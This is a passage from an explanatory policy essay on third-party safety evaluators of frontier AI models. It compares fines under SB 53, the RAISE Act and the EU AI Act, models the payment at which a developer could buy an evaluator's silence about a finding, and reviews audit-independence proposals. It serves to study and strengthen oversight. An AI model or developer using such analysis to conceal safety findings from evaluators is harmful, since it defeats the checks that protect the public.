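|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.1% | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1% to 0.3% | The developer |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 100% for Anthropic | The developer |

None of these fines applies to an evaluator that hides a finding. General fraud or bribery laws might, but the KPMG case showed how uncertain that can be when no law mentions the conduct directly.

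Under the extended condition, if exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million, a $1 million fine on the developer would make a reward unnecessary only if the chance of exposure were about 96%, almost the same as with no fine. A $1 billion fine would lower that threshold to about 49%. At a 10% chance of exposure, the $1 million American fine lowers the required reward by only $50,000, a thousandth of the reduction from the $1 billion European fine. These are maximum fines, and a developer would probably expect to pay less.

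The European Commission is closer to the principal in the economic models. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts, whom the Act requires to be independent of all AI providers. The developer doesn't choose these experts, can't end their access, and risks a fine if it refuses to give them access. The Commission could pay them and hire a second team to check their work. The Act doesn't make them depend on the developer for their next assignment, though it also doesn't offer them a reward for finding a serious flaw.

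A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, a developer shouldn't normally delay publication of research on models already on the market by more than 30 business days, whereas the American contracts leave this kind of delay to negotiation. The developer still appoints the evaluator for most tests before release.

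### Proposals for stricter audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes more demanding audits of developers' safety and security practices, with four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that could detect deliberate deception by the company. Moving up these levels affects the condition for preventing collusion mainly by raising the chance that somebody discovers a concealed finding.

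To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts that prevent a company from steering an audit away from the company's problems. Such contracts would have settled Apollo's dispute with OpenAI before the work began. Finally, they suggest looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which would have the same advantage as the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

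These measures make favours more expensive to deliver and easier to detect. If they raised the transfer cost from 2 to 4 and the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%, the required reward would fall from $448 million to $115 million, which is still more than METR's donors pledged in half a year. Audits at this level would have to be combined with lower stakes, heavier penalties or a second team for the largest releases.

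### Has an evaluator ever sold its silence?

Developers lawfully limit what AI evaluators can examine and publish. This problem is better documented than bribery, since there is no publicly documented case of a developer paying an evaluator to hide a finding. Gyges doesn't allege one, and the complaints about OpenAI's pilot concern what the assessors may see.

The lack of known collusion cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because successful collusion would leave no trace in the evaluators' report. The payments to the FDA's chemists took years to come out, while Anthropic's embedded evaluators only started work in October and OpenAI's pilot has barely begun. The companies have also had little to gain from bribing these evaluators so far, since neither has publicly promised to hold back a release because of what they find.
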